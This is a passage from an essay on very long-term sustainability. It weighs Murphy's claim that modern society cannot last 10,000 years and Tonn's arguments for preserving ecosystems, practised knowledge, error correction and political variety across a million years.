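Nearly all of these proposals assume there will be large, organised societies to run them. In *Sustainable Timescales*, Murphy thinks that nothing close to the present scale of modern society can last even 10,000 years, because it is running down its resources. He expects an age of recovery afterwards, perhaps with some "humble humans" surviving. If he is right, a World Court of Generations would disappear with modern society, and habits such as taking no more than the land can renew would matter more than any institution.

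A small society could also adapt to changes in sea level more easily, because a village of a few hundred people in lightly built houses could move inland in a season and a city like Shanghai could not.

The calculations for energy and materials support Murphy's case against continued growth, but they do not show that every large technological society must fail. Sunlight, common metals and careful recycling of phosphorus could support one of constant size. Murphy's objection is also hard to act on, because he does not explain how eight billion people could return to a much smaller way of life without famine and war. A managed change on that scale would need more government than exists today, at least for a few centuries. His case is a good reason to plan for institutions to fail, and so to protect first what survivors would need most.

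### What has to last and what can be replaced

Only things that people could not recreate in time need to last the whole million years. A habitable climate is one, because part of the carbon emitted today will still be in the air after 100,000 years. Biodiversity is an even clearer case, since ecosystems took about five million years to recover from the end-Permian extinction. As Tonn argues, people need to preserve functioning ecosystems in each region, with enough variety for evolution to continue.

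Knowledge is less fragile, because people can rediscover it. But they might need it before they can rediscover it, and books are little use without people who can read and apply them. Farming, medicine, metalworking and the scientific method therefore need people practising them in several places in every generation.

The ability to correct errors is the hardest to protect, because a government can destroy it while leaving everything else intact. Correcting errors requires records of what people tried, freedom to criticise those in charge, and more than one society to learn from. Tonn argues that if every country had the same political system, nobody could find out whether another would be better. But political variety makes it harder to agree on global limits, such as a ceiling on carbon emissions, so those limits should be few.

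States, treaties, assemblies, power stations and cities need only have successors. Buildings that last a century will need replacing 100 times in 10,000 years anyway, and the sea in the example rises by an average of ten centimetres per replacement. It would rise several times faster than that in the early centuries, and a port must stay near the water. But a town that rebuilt slightly higher each time could outlast all its buildings and governments.
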